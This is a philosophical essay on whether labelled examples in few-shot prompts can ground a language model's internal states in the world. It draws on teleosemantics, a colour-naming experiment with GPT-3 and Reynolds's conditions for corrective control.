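# Whether in-context learning from labelled examples supplies feedback about the world

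## Few-shot prompts, fixed weights and what makes a state represent something

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour in response to examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A model given three questions with their answers often does better on a fourth question than it would without them. Engineers value this effect because it adapts a model to a task without further training. Some philosophers hold that examples whose answers are true or false of the world can help to make a model's internal states represent the world. Judging that view requires some knowledge of how a model processes examples and a theory of what makes an internal state represent something.

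### How a language model arrives at an answer

A large language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that transform them. The last layer gives an estimated probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

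A forward pass involves weights and activations. The weights determine how each layer transforms its input, and they are the same for every text. The activations are the temporary values that the layers compute for a particular text, so a question about Peru and a question about Kenya produce different activations from the same weights. When people ask whether a model represents the city of Lima, they are usually asking whether some pattern of activations represents it.

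Training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining the model predicts the next token of a text that already exists. The training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe it, the aim is to minimise the negative log-likelihood of each token given the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights θ, this quantity is

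L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The formula does not take truth into account, so a false sentence in the training text affects the weights in the same way as a true one.

Post-training then changes the weights to turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two responses, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a second model to predict the human judgements, then adjusts the language model to score well according to that second model. If the judges prefer accurate answers, their standard of accuracy helps determine the weights.

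### A prompt with examples in it

The text that a model receives is its prompt. A few-shot prompt shows several worked examples of a task before the question that the model has to answer:

```
What is the capital of Kenya? Nairobi
What is the capital of Peru? Lima
What is the capital of Norway? Oslo
What is the capital of Mongolia?
```

Each of the first three lines is a labelled example. In the second line, the input is the question about Peru and the label is the prompt's answer, "Lima". The last line has only an input, and the model has to supply the label.

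A label can be false. If the person writing the prompt put "Cusco" after the question about Peru, the line would still be a labelled example with the same input. A verdict, unlike a label, is text that assesses an answer, such as "Incorrect" in "What is the capital of Peru? Cusco. Incorrect." An answer that comes with a verdict is a marked answer. The four lines above contain three labels and no verdicts, and a person wrote the three answers before the model ran. If feedback is a signal about how a system's own output compares with a standard, it is therefore not obvious that these answers can count as feedback.

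Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give the procedure a formal definition. Let C be the set of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), with an instruction if there is one, and let x be the new input. The model scores each candidate answer y in the light of C and x, and the prediction is the candidate with the highest score. In the simplest case the score is the probability that the model gives to the answer:

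ŷ = argmax_y p_θ(y | C, x)

Replacing "Lima" with "Cusco" changes C but not θ. Any influence "Lima" has on the answer about Mongolia comes through the activations that the model computes from the prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, would use the same pairs to adjust θ, after which the model would not need to be shown them again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that fine-tuning requires updates to the model and in-context learning does not.

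*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularised the current use of "in-context learning" and "few-shot" for language models. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and tested it with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as fitted into its input, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, and it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

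The weights were identical in all three conditions, so the extra 6.9 percentage points came from the text of the prompt. They may not have come from the facts in the labels, because examples also show what form an answer should take. Brown and colleagues observe that people can need this too. For example, a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash doesn't specify the table's format or contents. They chose their terms to stay neutral on whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one seen in pretraining.

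The effect lasts as long as the examples remain in the context, the text on which the model is running. If the model receives the question about Mongolia in a new prompt without the other three lines, it behaves as if it had never processed them, because they left its weights unchanged. A program may save the examples and insert them into a later prompt. A developer may also train the model on them, but that changes the weights and is no longer in-context learning. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that developers now combine language models with retrieval, external memory and tools. They ask what would carry any content in such a system: the base model, the temporary state of the whole assembly, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. For in-context learning with nothing saved, the question is whether the activations carry content.

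### What makes a state about something

Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears whenever a prompt concerns Lima. The pattern might be about the city, or only about the word "Lima" and the words that tend to occur near it. Referential grounding is the connection that makes an internal state be about a thing in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their conditions for this connection from teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a state is about partly by what the state is for. A state can be for something without having a designer. On the usual version, its function is the effect that led a past selection process to keep states of that type. The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) reduces the theory to two conditions: the state must stand in an appropriate causal-informational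 relation to the thing it is about, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The stock example is the frog. Heeger (2003), in *Perception Lecture Notes*, recounts how Jerry Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve in 1959. One group of fibres came to be called "bug perceivers". These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of the frog's habitat in front of the animal. They responded strongly when the experimenters used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

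Small things that move against their background cause activity in these fibres, so the activity reliably goes with them and carries information about them, as smoke does about fire. Every effect carries information about its cause in this sense, but smoke represents fire only for a system that uses it as a sign of fire. The frog does use its signal, which makes its tongue shoot out. In ancestral frogs, the signal went with flies often enough for the tongue to bring in food, and frogs with the mechanism left more descendants because of it.

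The theory includes the history because a representation must be capable of being wrong, and information alone does not allow for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this problem, which it credits to Jerry Fodor, with a crude theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, the crude theory implies that the frog made no mistake, because the pellet caused the signal and so the signal meant "fly or pellet". The same reasoning turns every apparent error into a success. Appealing to functions avoids this result, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. If selection kept the signal because it went with food, then a signal set off by a pellet is a misrepresentation, however regularly pellets set it off.

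Frogs and toads are easy to fool. In *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination at the absolute visual threshold*, Yovanovich, Koskela and colleagues (2017) moved printed dummies measuring 0.5 by 1.5 cm back and forth in front of five toads and three frogs. All eight animals showed prey-catching behaviour from the first trial.

Whether a frog misrepresents anything when it snaps at a pellet depends on the version of the theory. Ruth Millikan looks to the system that uses the signal. On her account the frog is in error, because the tongue could feed ancestral frogs in the usual way only when food was there. Karen Neander looks to the system that produces the signal. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On her account the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", so a frog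 that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes no error. Error is still possible, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand, but it is rarer. Both philosophers accept that a function fixes the content, but they disagree about which function a given history confers. The same disagreement can arise over a language model.

A related difficulty is explaining why the signal in the frog's eye is about the fly and not about the light through which the eye detects it. Neander answers that selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the fly, and not the other way round. Text plays the role for a language model that light plays for the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the proximate function of a pretrained model is to predict tokens, but argue that this can be a means to a further, world-involving function, one whose success or failure depends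 on how things are outside language. This is a claim about the model's history, so it needs evidence from that history, and the fact that text carries information about the world is not enough to establish it.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* lists theorists who hold that individual learning, like evolution, can confer functions. They include Fred Dretske, who appealed to conditioning, and Justin Garson, who would count a process as selection if it retains some items and discards others, even when nothing makes copies of itself. Rewards can confer functions only if they alter what the system does. In the experiment with the dummies, frogs got a mealworm for snapping at green and nothing for snapping at blue. After 120 trials they still chose between the two colours at chance, so the rewards had not produced any response to colour.

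Tying content to history implies that two models with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. The two would give the same answers to every prompt, but on their account the accidental model's states would represent nothing. Many philosophers find the corresponding verdict about an accidental duplicate of a person hard to believe, and some, such as Bence Nanay, define functions without reference to the past to avoid it. Anyone who keeps the historical view has to accept that inspecting a model's weights and activations cannot settle what they represent, because that also depends on what process put them there and why it kept them.

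The selection requirement is the hard one for in-context learning to meet. Models train on text written by people who live in the world, so it is fairly easy to grant that their activations carry information about the world. But a forward pass does not change the weights, its activations are temporary, and it is not clear what in it could count as selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples in a prompt can set an objective which the model then optimises as it runs, and that this favours some activations over others. How much this suggestion can establish depends on two questions. The first is whether the labels in a prompt act as feedback about the world or are only more text from which the model predicts. The second is whether in-context learning optimises a target of its own or whether that target is next-token prediction under another description.

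## The argument that labelled examples tie a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to prompts partly because of a difficulty with pretraining. Pretraining involves something like selection, since it keeps the weights that predict well. But a prediction succeeds when the predicted token comes next in a text, which is a fact about the text. They allow that this standard may support relational grounding, in which a word gets part of its meaning from its relations to other words. But it looks inadequate to make one of the model's internal states represent the city of Lima.

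### Proximate and ultimate functions

They avoid the difficulty by distinguishing two levels of function. A language model's proximate function, what it does directly on every occasion, is to predict the next token. An ultimate function is a further goal that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a state of affairs accurately or solving a problem about the world.

A model's proximate and ultimate functions have different standards of success. Suppose a quiz page in the training data wrongly gives Cusco as the capital of Peru. A model that predicts "Cusco" there has succeeded at its proximate function, although the answer is false. If the model also has the ultimate function of answering correctly, it has failed at that one.

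A model acquires an ultimate function only if something in its history favoured certain internal states because they served that function. It is not enough that people find its answers useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a simplified case of preference tuning, in which judges rank responses only by truthfulness. Internal states that carry information about the facts help to produce the preferred responses, so tuning favours those states because they carry that information. Whether they perform their function then depends on the facts as well as on patterns in text.

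They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes have the same result. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves. Keeping track of the board was an efficient way to predict the next token, so the proximate function may have given rise to the ultimate function of predicting legal moves. One might object that the rules of a game, like the meanings of "and" and "or", consist only of relations among symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a game's pieces and positions are not parts of language and make up a small world of their own.

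### The argument about prompts, premise by premise

The argument about few-shot prompts applies the same pattern to a process that leaves the weights alone. It has four premises:

1. A few-shot prompt can set a standard of success that depends on how the world is.
2. The model adjusts its answers to that standard.
3. This adjustment is genuine learning, because it amounts to optimisation.
4. Learning of this kind gives internal states world-involving functions.

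If the model's states also carry information about the relevant things, then some of those states can represent them while the examples are in the context.

The prompt about capital cities illustrates the first premise. "Ulaanbaatar" completes it correctly because of a fact about Mongolia. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière find the premise most plausible where a prompt explicitly or implicitly demands true or adequate answers. They point out that some commercial chatbots add hidden text to the user's input, which may include an instruction to be honest. The model's only contact with Mongolia is through what people write, but they do not consider this a problem. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. A model can similarly get information from a label written by someone who knows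 the answer.

The second premise is an empirical claim about behaviour. It requires the labels to affect the model's answers in some way beyond showing that an answer should be a single word or the name of a city.

Premise three has to distinguish in-context learning from ordinary sensitivity to input. A pocket calculator gives different results when someone presses different keys, but nobody thinks it learns from the key presses. Optimisation is meant to supply the distinction. If a forward pass uses the examples to improve some quantity step by step, it has more in common with training than the calculator does.

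The fourth premise comes from teleosemantics, where several theorists hold that learning within one lifetime can confer functions. It yields the conclusion only if what the model optimises is the standard in the first premise. A process that optimised agreement with whatever labels appeared in the prompt would confer the function of agreeing with labels.

### The 2023 and 2025 versions

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the third premise differently in the two preprint versions of their paper. In 2023 they relied on work that likened in-context learning to gradient descent, the training procedure that calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Some researchers had argued that a forward pass over a set of examples can change a model's answer in the same way as this adjustment. The weights do not move,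 so the descent is "virtual". If the two are equivalent, in-context learning arguably counts as learning for the same reason that fine-tuning does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accepted that the resulting grounding would last only as long as the effect of the examples.

In the 2025 version they argue instead that the model constructs an implicit objective from the examples, and that optimising this objective during the forward pass selects some activations over others. This claim about the mechanism is weaker. If gradient descent turned out to be a poor description of what large models do with examples, the 2023 defence would fail, but the 2025 defence could still hold, because a model might optimise an objective by some other method. But a defender of the newer version has to explain in what sense the process kept some activations because of their effects.

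The 2025 version also relies less on this argument than the 2023 version did. The earlier version treats few-shot prompts as a possible source of world-involving functions, though a more speculative one than fine-tuning. It extends the point to systems that take images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-E. It predicts that these systems will achieve referential grounding in tasks with worldly standards because they can learn in context. The later version names two sources of world-involving functions, preference tuning and pretraining. On its account, a system built by attaching an image encoder to a language model inherits whatever grounding the language model already had.

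The abstract of Coelho Mollo and Millière's journal version, published in February 2026, states the two conditions on referential grounding and does not mention in-context learning. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, likewise presents the published position as those two conditions plus a distinction between five kinds of grounding. In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one, offer the argument from board games more tentatively, and do not discuss prompts. So if the argument about prompts fails, that does not undermine their general view that language models can represent the world.

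### An experiment with colours and directions

The argument's main example of a prompt whose correct answers depend on the world is an experiment in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022). The experiment tested whether a model trained only on text could connect words to a simple representation of space or colour after a few examples.

For directions, the "world" was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, and the label was a word for the position of the 1. A grid with the 1 at the far right of the middle row might carry the label "right". One set of labels had six spatial words, such as "left" and "top", and another had the eight main compass directions. For colours, the input was an RGB code, three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue light to mix, and the label was one of 367 colour names. The code (255, 0, 0) goes with "red". The prompts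 gave the code and asked for the name, although Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the task as mapping colour words to codes.

Patel and Pavlick used GPT-3 and four versions of its much smaller predecessor GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. In the easier test, a prompt contained 20 labelled grids covering all the words in the set, and the model had to label a grid of a new size or with the 1 in a new place. In the harder test, the examples left out the words the model had to produce. A prompt might contain grids labelled north, east and northeast, followed by a grid whose correct label was "southwest". For colours, the prompt contained the six primary and secondary colours and 57 others from one region of colour space, such as shades close to red, and the model had to label colours outside that region. A variant drew the examples at random from the whole space.

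Web pages often list RGB codes beside colour names, so a model might succeed by recalling those pairs. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick built rotated worlds by turning the whole colour space 90, 180 or 270 degrees around an axis, which gave each name a different code but preserved the relations among the names. They turned the compass in the same way, and swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". They compared these with random worlds, where they assigned names without preserving any relations. If the model was mapping one structure onto another, it should have done equally well in the true and rotated worlds and badly in the random ones.

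GPT-3's results fit that prediction. The table below shows the percentage of questions it got right with its first answer. The last column shows the percentage expected from guessing randomly among the category's words.

| Test | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial words, new grids | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| Compass words, new grids | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
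| Spatial words missing from the prompt | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Compass words missing from the prompt | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Colours from another region | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Colours, examples drawn at random | 42 | 41 | 14 | 0 |

The four smaller models scored between 6% and 16% with true labels across all these tests, and on directions they did no better than guessing. GPT-3 also answered with a word of the right kind 98% of the time, compared with 53% for the smallest model. When it got a colour wrong, it tended to name a nearby one, such as "wine" for "dark red".

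Lenient scoring raised the colour results, because Patel and Pavlick counted an answer as right if it was part of the correct name. "Green" passed for "dark green", and the prompt always included the basic colours, so a model could score by naming the nearest one. When they required an exact match, the 42% in the last row fell to 19%. GPT-3 also failed to combine directions. After seeing examples of only north, south, east and west, it correctly labelled grids for northeast and the other intermediate directions 12% of the time, about the rate of guessing.

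The examples still made a large difference. Given only an RGB code, GPT-3 produced the right name 7.3% of the time, and given only a grid, the models tended to write more grids. Some of the improvement must have come from the examples showing that the answer should be a name. But in the rotated worlds, a model that had learned only the format would have given each colour its usual name, and nearly all of those answers would have counted as wrong. GPT-3 must also have used the pairings themselves. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least if the standard in question is the one the labels set.

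### What the rotated labels imply

The same result casts doubt on the first premise. In a rotated prompt, the code for a shade of red may be labelled with the name of a shade of blue. GPT-3 followed such labels about as readily as true ones, scoring 21% with rotated labels and 23% with true ones on colours from another region. Its answers counted as correct when they fitted the rotated scheme, even though they were false by ordinary usage. This suggests that the model adjusts to whatever mapping the prompt contains, and that the labels provide information about the world only if the person who wrote the prompt chose labels that match it.

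Patel and Pavlick wanted this outcome. They compare the model to someone lost in the woods who is wrongly told that east is north. That person will infer that west is south, because the inference depends on how the directions relate to one another. They aimed to show that the model had learned a structure of relations from text and could fit it onto a new space, and the rotated worlds support that. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also requires that success with true labels depend on how colours are.

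They could reply that how a learner would have responded to different teaching does not settle what it has learned. A child whose parents swapped "red" and "blue" would learn the swapped words just as easily, yet we still take other children's colour words to be about colours. On a historical theory, the same learning process can give two learners different functions if their lessons differ, so a prompt with true labels might confer the function of naming colours even if one with rotated labels confers a different function.

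This reply has some force, but it leaves open which function a true prompt confers. Theories of selection identify a state's function with the effect that explains why the state persisted. In both kinds of prompt, an answer succeeded because it continued the pattern of pairings in the examples. The labels in one of the prompts are also true, but the explanation seems to work without that fact. The frog's visual signal raises a similar problem, but a frog that caught nothing nourishing would have starved, so the difference between food and other small things affected which frogs survived. There was no such consequence for GPT-3 during the prompt, and for this and other reasons it is doubtful that the labels make the model answerable to the world.

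On a more generous reading of the rotated prompts, pairing the code for red with the word "blue" introduces a new use for "blue" instead of making a false statement. GPT-3's answers would then be true in the prompt's vocabulary, and the model could be tracking the same colours under different names. This would remove the conflict with the first premise. However, an RGB code is three numbers in the text, and arithmetic is enough to tell which codes are close to each other. The experiment measured answers but not activations, so it cannot show whether any internal state was about colours or only about the numbers.

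In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a theory of content for neural networks should, among other things, distinguish content from mere correlation and explain how error is possible. The rotated prompts are a hard case for the second requirement. If the examples alone determine what counts as success, a model that follows false examples makes no mistake, while a model that ignores them and gives the true name makes one. To count the first answer as the error, a defender of the argument has to appeal to a standard that does not come from the labels in the prompt, such as an instruction to answer truthfully or the model's earlier training.

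The low scores with random labels point to pretraining. GPT-3 could name colours missing from the prompt only when the names kept their usual relations to one another, which it had learned in pretraining. Rhee argues that people's dealings with the world leave traces in how words relate to each other, that training turns these traces into stable numerical relations, and that any reference a model has must come through those relations. If so, the examples in a prompt might only activate a connection that pretraining had already made. That would be compatible with the 2025 version of the paper, which counts pretraining as one of two sources of grounding, but the prompt would contribute little of what it was supposed to.

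The fourth premise faces another empirical difficulty. According to the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, a state represents something only if the system uses the information that the state carries. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports experiments in which prompts gave words new meanings. Open-weight models had trouble using these meanings to predict the next token or do a further task, even where their activations encoded them. The leading closed reasoning models of early 2026 could not reliably use new patterns of this kind either. GPT-3 did use the pairings in the colour prompts, so the problem isn't universal. Still, finding information about the examples in a model's activations isn't enough to show that those activations have the function of carrying it.

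### Grindrod's objection and the reply

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, discusses the 2023 version of the argument. He reports the suggestion that a prompt with one or more worked examples can give a model a standard of correctness beyond predicting tokens, and so the model may gain a world-involving function on the fly. He does not answer this suggestion separately. His objections concern pretraining and fine-tuning, which leaves open how far they apply to in-context learning.

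His argument against pretraining is a thought experiment about a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions do not refer to anything. The model would plausibly predict the next token impressively well and produce new text that fitted the patterns of its training text. Success at prediction therefore does not require any connection to the world.

Someone could also give this model a few-shot prompt in the artificial language, and it might pick up the pattern as well as GPT-3 picked up the rotated colours. It would then be adjusting by the same kind of process as in-context learning in English, even though the labels would not be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only that a prompt *can* set a worldly standard, and this one does not. But suppose another prompt paired words of the artificial language with thermometer readings,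 one word for freezing weather and another for hot. Their argument implies that a dozen such examples could be enough to give some of the model's states functions concerning temperature. A reader who finds that hard to believe probably doubts premise three or four.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively minor procedure, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between a model having meaning and lacking it. Language models perform so well that people ask whether they have meaningful states, and pretraining is responsible for most of that performance. He cites GPT-3, which outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it.

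Grindrod does not conclude that the output of language models is meaningless. He thinks theories of mental content are the wrong place to look and theories of linguistic meaning give a better result, because the meaning of a speaker's words can depend on a language that already exists. On such a view, "Lima" in a model's answer could refer to the city through the established use of the name, so the labels in the prompt would not have to supply the connection.

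In the 2025 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that Grindrod confuses what makes a model's output impressive with what makes its states about anything. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any such states. A procedure that adds little to performance can still introduce a new standard of correctness, and that standard is what matters for referential grounding.

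This seems right as an answer to the complaint about size, and it applies to prompts as well. Performance would also be a poor measure of how much a prompt matters. On the trivia questions that Brown and colleagues used, examples raised GPT-3's score only modestly. With colours, accuracy rose from 7.3% with the code alone to 42% with 70 examples, under the lenient scoring. It would be strange to conclude that examples confer meaning in the colour task but not in the trivia task.

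The rest of the reply is harder to apply to few-shot prompts. Preference tuning introduces a new standard because judges assess the model's responses, their assessments change the weights, and the changed weights produce later answers. Someone who grants that this is selection can agree that the amount of it does not matter. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, nobody assesses an answer the model has given, and the weights stay the same. The claim that a small amount of selection is enough does not help if none has taken place. The defence of prompts therefore rests on the claim that optimisation occurs within the forward pass, which the reply to Grindrod does not independently support.

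Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two thought experiments that bear on this issue. In the first, a model that has only been pretrained ends up, by coincidence, with the same weights as one that has also had preference tuning. They hold that it would lack whatever grounding the other model owes to preference tuning, even though the two behave identically. In the second, an untrained model matches a trained one by chance. They think its states represent nothing, but that even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give it world-involving functions.

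They do not ask what would happen if the untrained model received a few-shot prompt instead. It would respond exactly as its trained twin does, so if in-context learning is learning in the relevant sense, a list of capital cities should give some of the untrained model's activations content within a single forward pass. A defender who accepts this must hold that the examples can give activations content without any training. A defender who rejects it must say that the trained twin's activations get their content at least partly from the training that made the model able to use examples, in which case the prompt is not a separate source of grounding.

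## When a label is feedback, and whether it is about the world

A prompt is a source of grounding in its own right only if its examples contribute something that training did not. According to the argument's first premise, they contribute a standard of success that depends on how the world is. A standard affects a learner only if something compares the learner's performance with it. In most learning, feedback makes that comparison, so it matters whether a label in a prompt is feedback and, if it is, what the feedback is about.

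### Feedback and its neighbours

Feedback is a signal that reflects how a system's output compares with a standard and can change what the system does next. A pupil who writes "Cusco" in a geography test and gets the paper back with a cross beside that answer has received feedback. An answer key that the teacher printed before the test is not feedback, because it would be the same whatever the pupil wrote. The pupil can produce feedback from the key by checking her answers against it.

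Demonstrations, evidence and instructions can help a learner without being feedback. A demonstration shows someone doing the task well. Evidence is information about how things are, whether or not anyone has attempted an answer. An instruction states what to do, such as "Give only the name of the city". A reward is a score for an output, which a learning process uses to make similar outputs more or less likely. Rewards are a kind of feedback, but they give little information, since a score of zero for "Cusco" does not include the right answer.

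"The capital of Peru is Lima" is evidence when it appears at the top of a prompt, and feedback when a user types it in response to the model's answer "Cusco". In the few-shot prompt about capital cities, the label "Lima" shows the form of an answer and gives evidence about Peru. It is not feedback under the definition, because it would have been there whatever the model was going to answer.

The texts used in pretraining also existed before the model made any predictions, yet training gets feedback from them. According to Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, this feedback comes from the training program's comparison of each prediction with the real next token. No such program runs while a model processes a few-shot prompt.

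### Whether a model checks itself against the labels

A defender of the premise can reply that the model makes the comparison itself. A language model computes a prediction at every position in a prompt, although generating text requires only the last one. At the question mark in "What is the capital of Peru?", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the token that follows is the label. (Assume for simplicity that each city's name is one token.) If the model gave "Lima" a probability of 0.95 and the label is "Lima", the negative log-likelihood is about 0.05. If the label is instead "Cusco", to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Each label therefore has an associated error, even before the model produces any text.

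The error can change the model's behaviour only if some part of the model registers it. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* explains that each layer contains attention heads, through which the vectors of different tokens influence one another, and a network that transforms each vector separately. In GPT-type models, a token's vector can influence only the vectors of later tokens, and only in higher layers. The finished prediction at the question mark comes out of the last layer, so it never reaches the label's position. But the lower layers may already have computed a provisional answer at the question mark. Attention can carry that answer to the label's position, where higher layers could compare it with the label, though the architecture does not guarantee that training will produce this comparison.

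If trained models do make the comparison, the standard is the next token of the prompt, whether true or false, just as in pretraining. In the figures above, a model that would have answered correctly gets almost no error from "Lima" and a large one from the false label "Cusco", so adjusting to the error would make it less accurate. Implicit prediction may therefore turn a label into feedback about what the prompt contains. The label is also feedback about Peru only if something connects it with Peru, and in a typical prompt that is the writer's knowledge.

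### Inherited and live answerability

Reynolds (August 2026) offers a way to assess such connections in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. Reynolds accepts that language models may have states with content and asks whether errors can be detected and repaired once a model is in use. An output is answerable to a target to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect whether the system produces, accepts, corrects or withdraws the output. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable to the sample if it comes from a calibrated assay, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake. The same sentence, with the same truth conditions, is only weakly answerable if a model produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports.

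Reynolds applies these terms to an arrangement, which is a model together with the prompts, records, tools, sensors and human reviewers at work in a particular task. A label is therefore part of the arrangement, though not part of the model. The person who wrote the label may also be part of the arrangement, if they can still correct the model's output.

Models inherit some answerability from the texts they are trained on. Over the years, editors and geographers have corrected mistakes about capital cities, and the corrected texts have shaped the weights of today's models. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that the past corrections were aimed at the facts, so training on human writing is not enough. A model trained on dense propaganda, for example, inherits patterns that propagandists adjusted to suit an audience or a party line.

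Live answerability requires a current route for a new mismatch to affect the output. Once training has ended, the weights provide no such route. Reynolds gives the example of a model that learned arithmetic against an automatic checker. The checker corrected the model's outputs by an independent standard during training, but the finished model cannot be used to tell whether today's figure is right.

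A live route can bring in new information without enabling the arrangement to repair its mistakes. Reynolds calls the ability to detect and repair new errors corrective control, and gives five conditions for it:

1. **Target access.** Changes in the target reach the arrangement through a working route.
2. **Detectability.** The arrangement can register a mismatch against a standard that it can consult.
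3. **Independence of the check.** The checking signal does not simply repeat the error that it is supposed to catch.
4. **Attribution.** The mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. **Effective uptake.** The arrangement can make a change that brings the output closer to the target, and can make it in time.

An arrangement has to meet all five conditions at least minimally, and along one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts. If everybody ignores the warnings, the arrangement meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, uptake. Above the minimum, each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Reynolds does not combine them into a score. Independence, for instance, depends on how often the checker makes the same mistake when the generator is wrong, which has to be weighed against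 how often the checker interferes with correct outputs.

### The conditions applied to five prompts

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków after a model has finished training. The model will go on answering "Warsaw", which is now false. The table below covers five kinds of prompt, including one that gives the new capital. In the table, the target is the truth about whatever the label or correction concerns. Reynolds's examples are mostly about retrieval, measurement and running code, so the table's verdicts extend the account to cases it was not designed for.

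| Prompt | Target access | Detectability | Independence | Attribution | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true label that the model would have given anyway: Peru, Lima | Yes, through the writer | No error to detect | Weak if writer and model relied on the same texts | Precise | Nothing to repair |
| A true label about an event after training: Poland, Kraków | Yes, through the writer | Yes, if the model registers the conflict with its training | Strong | Precise | Yes, if the model uses the label |
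| A false label: Peru, Cusco | No | Only of a conflict between label and model | The label adds an error of its own | Precise but misleading | Any change makes the answer worse |
| A correction of the model's own answer | Depends on the corrector | Yes | Depends on the corrector's source | Precise with the right answer, coarse with only a verdict | Yes, within the session |
| A pasted instrument reading or test result | Yes, if it is current | Yes | Usually strong | Varies with the detail of the result | Yes, if the model can revise and try again |

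The first row does not show that true labels are useless. Reynolds distinguishes the capacity to correct errors from how often a system uses it, since a nearly flawless system rarely needs to. If the model would otherwise have answered "Cusco", the label "Lima" could have exposed the mistake. But when a prompt consists of facts that the model already gets right, the labels cannot make its answers about those facts more accurate. Any improvement must come from something else, such as the form of the answers.

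The label about Kraków has a better claim. Suppose the prompt goes on to ask whether Poland's capital is north or south of Łódź. Warsaw is to the north and Kraków to the south, so a model that uses the label will change a false answer to a true one because of an event that its training data could not have contained. This is live answerability, but it is not feedback by the definition above, because the writer would have put "Kraków" whatever the model was going to answer. A label can therefore make a model's answer answerable to a new fact simply by being evidence of that fact. This helps the first premise, which mentions a standard and does not strictly require feedback.

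However, the label does this only for questions about Poland. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the question is about a case not covered by the examples. No label for Peru, Kenya or Norway would change if Mongolia moved its capital, so none of them gives the arrangement access to the fact that makes "Ulaanbaatar" correct. They can still correct the model's choice of task. If a prompt pairs Australia with Canberra, for example, the task is unlikely to be naming each country's largest city. Labels do more when a rule connects the cases. With colour codes, an example of one shade of green is evidence about how to name another. But a single pair does not show which of its features matter, so attribution to a rule is much weaker than attribution to a fact.

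The false label raises a harder problem. "What is the capital of Poland? Kraków" is true in Williams's story and false today, but the same model will compute the same activations from it in both cases. Whether the label provides access to the facts depends entirely on where its writer got the answer. Reynolds can accept this, because answerability belongs to the arrangement. Anyone who holds a historical theory of content has to accept it too.

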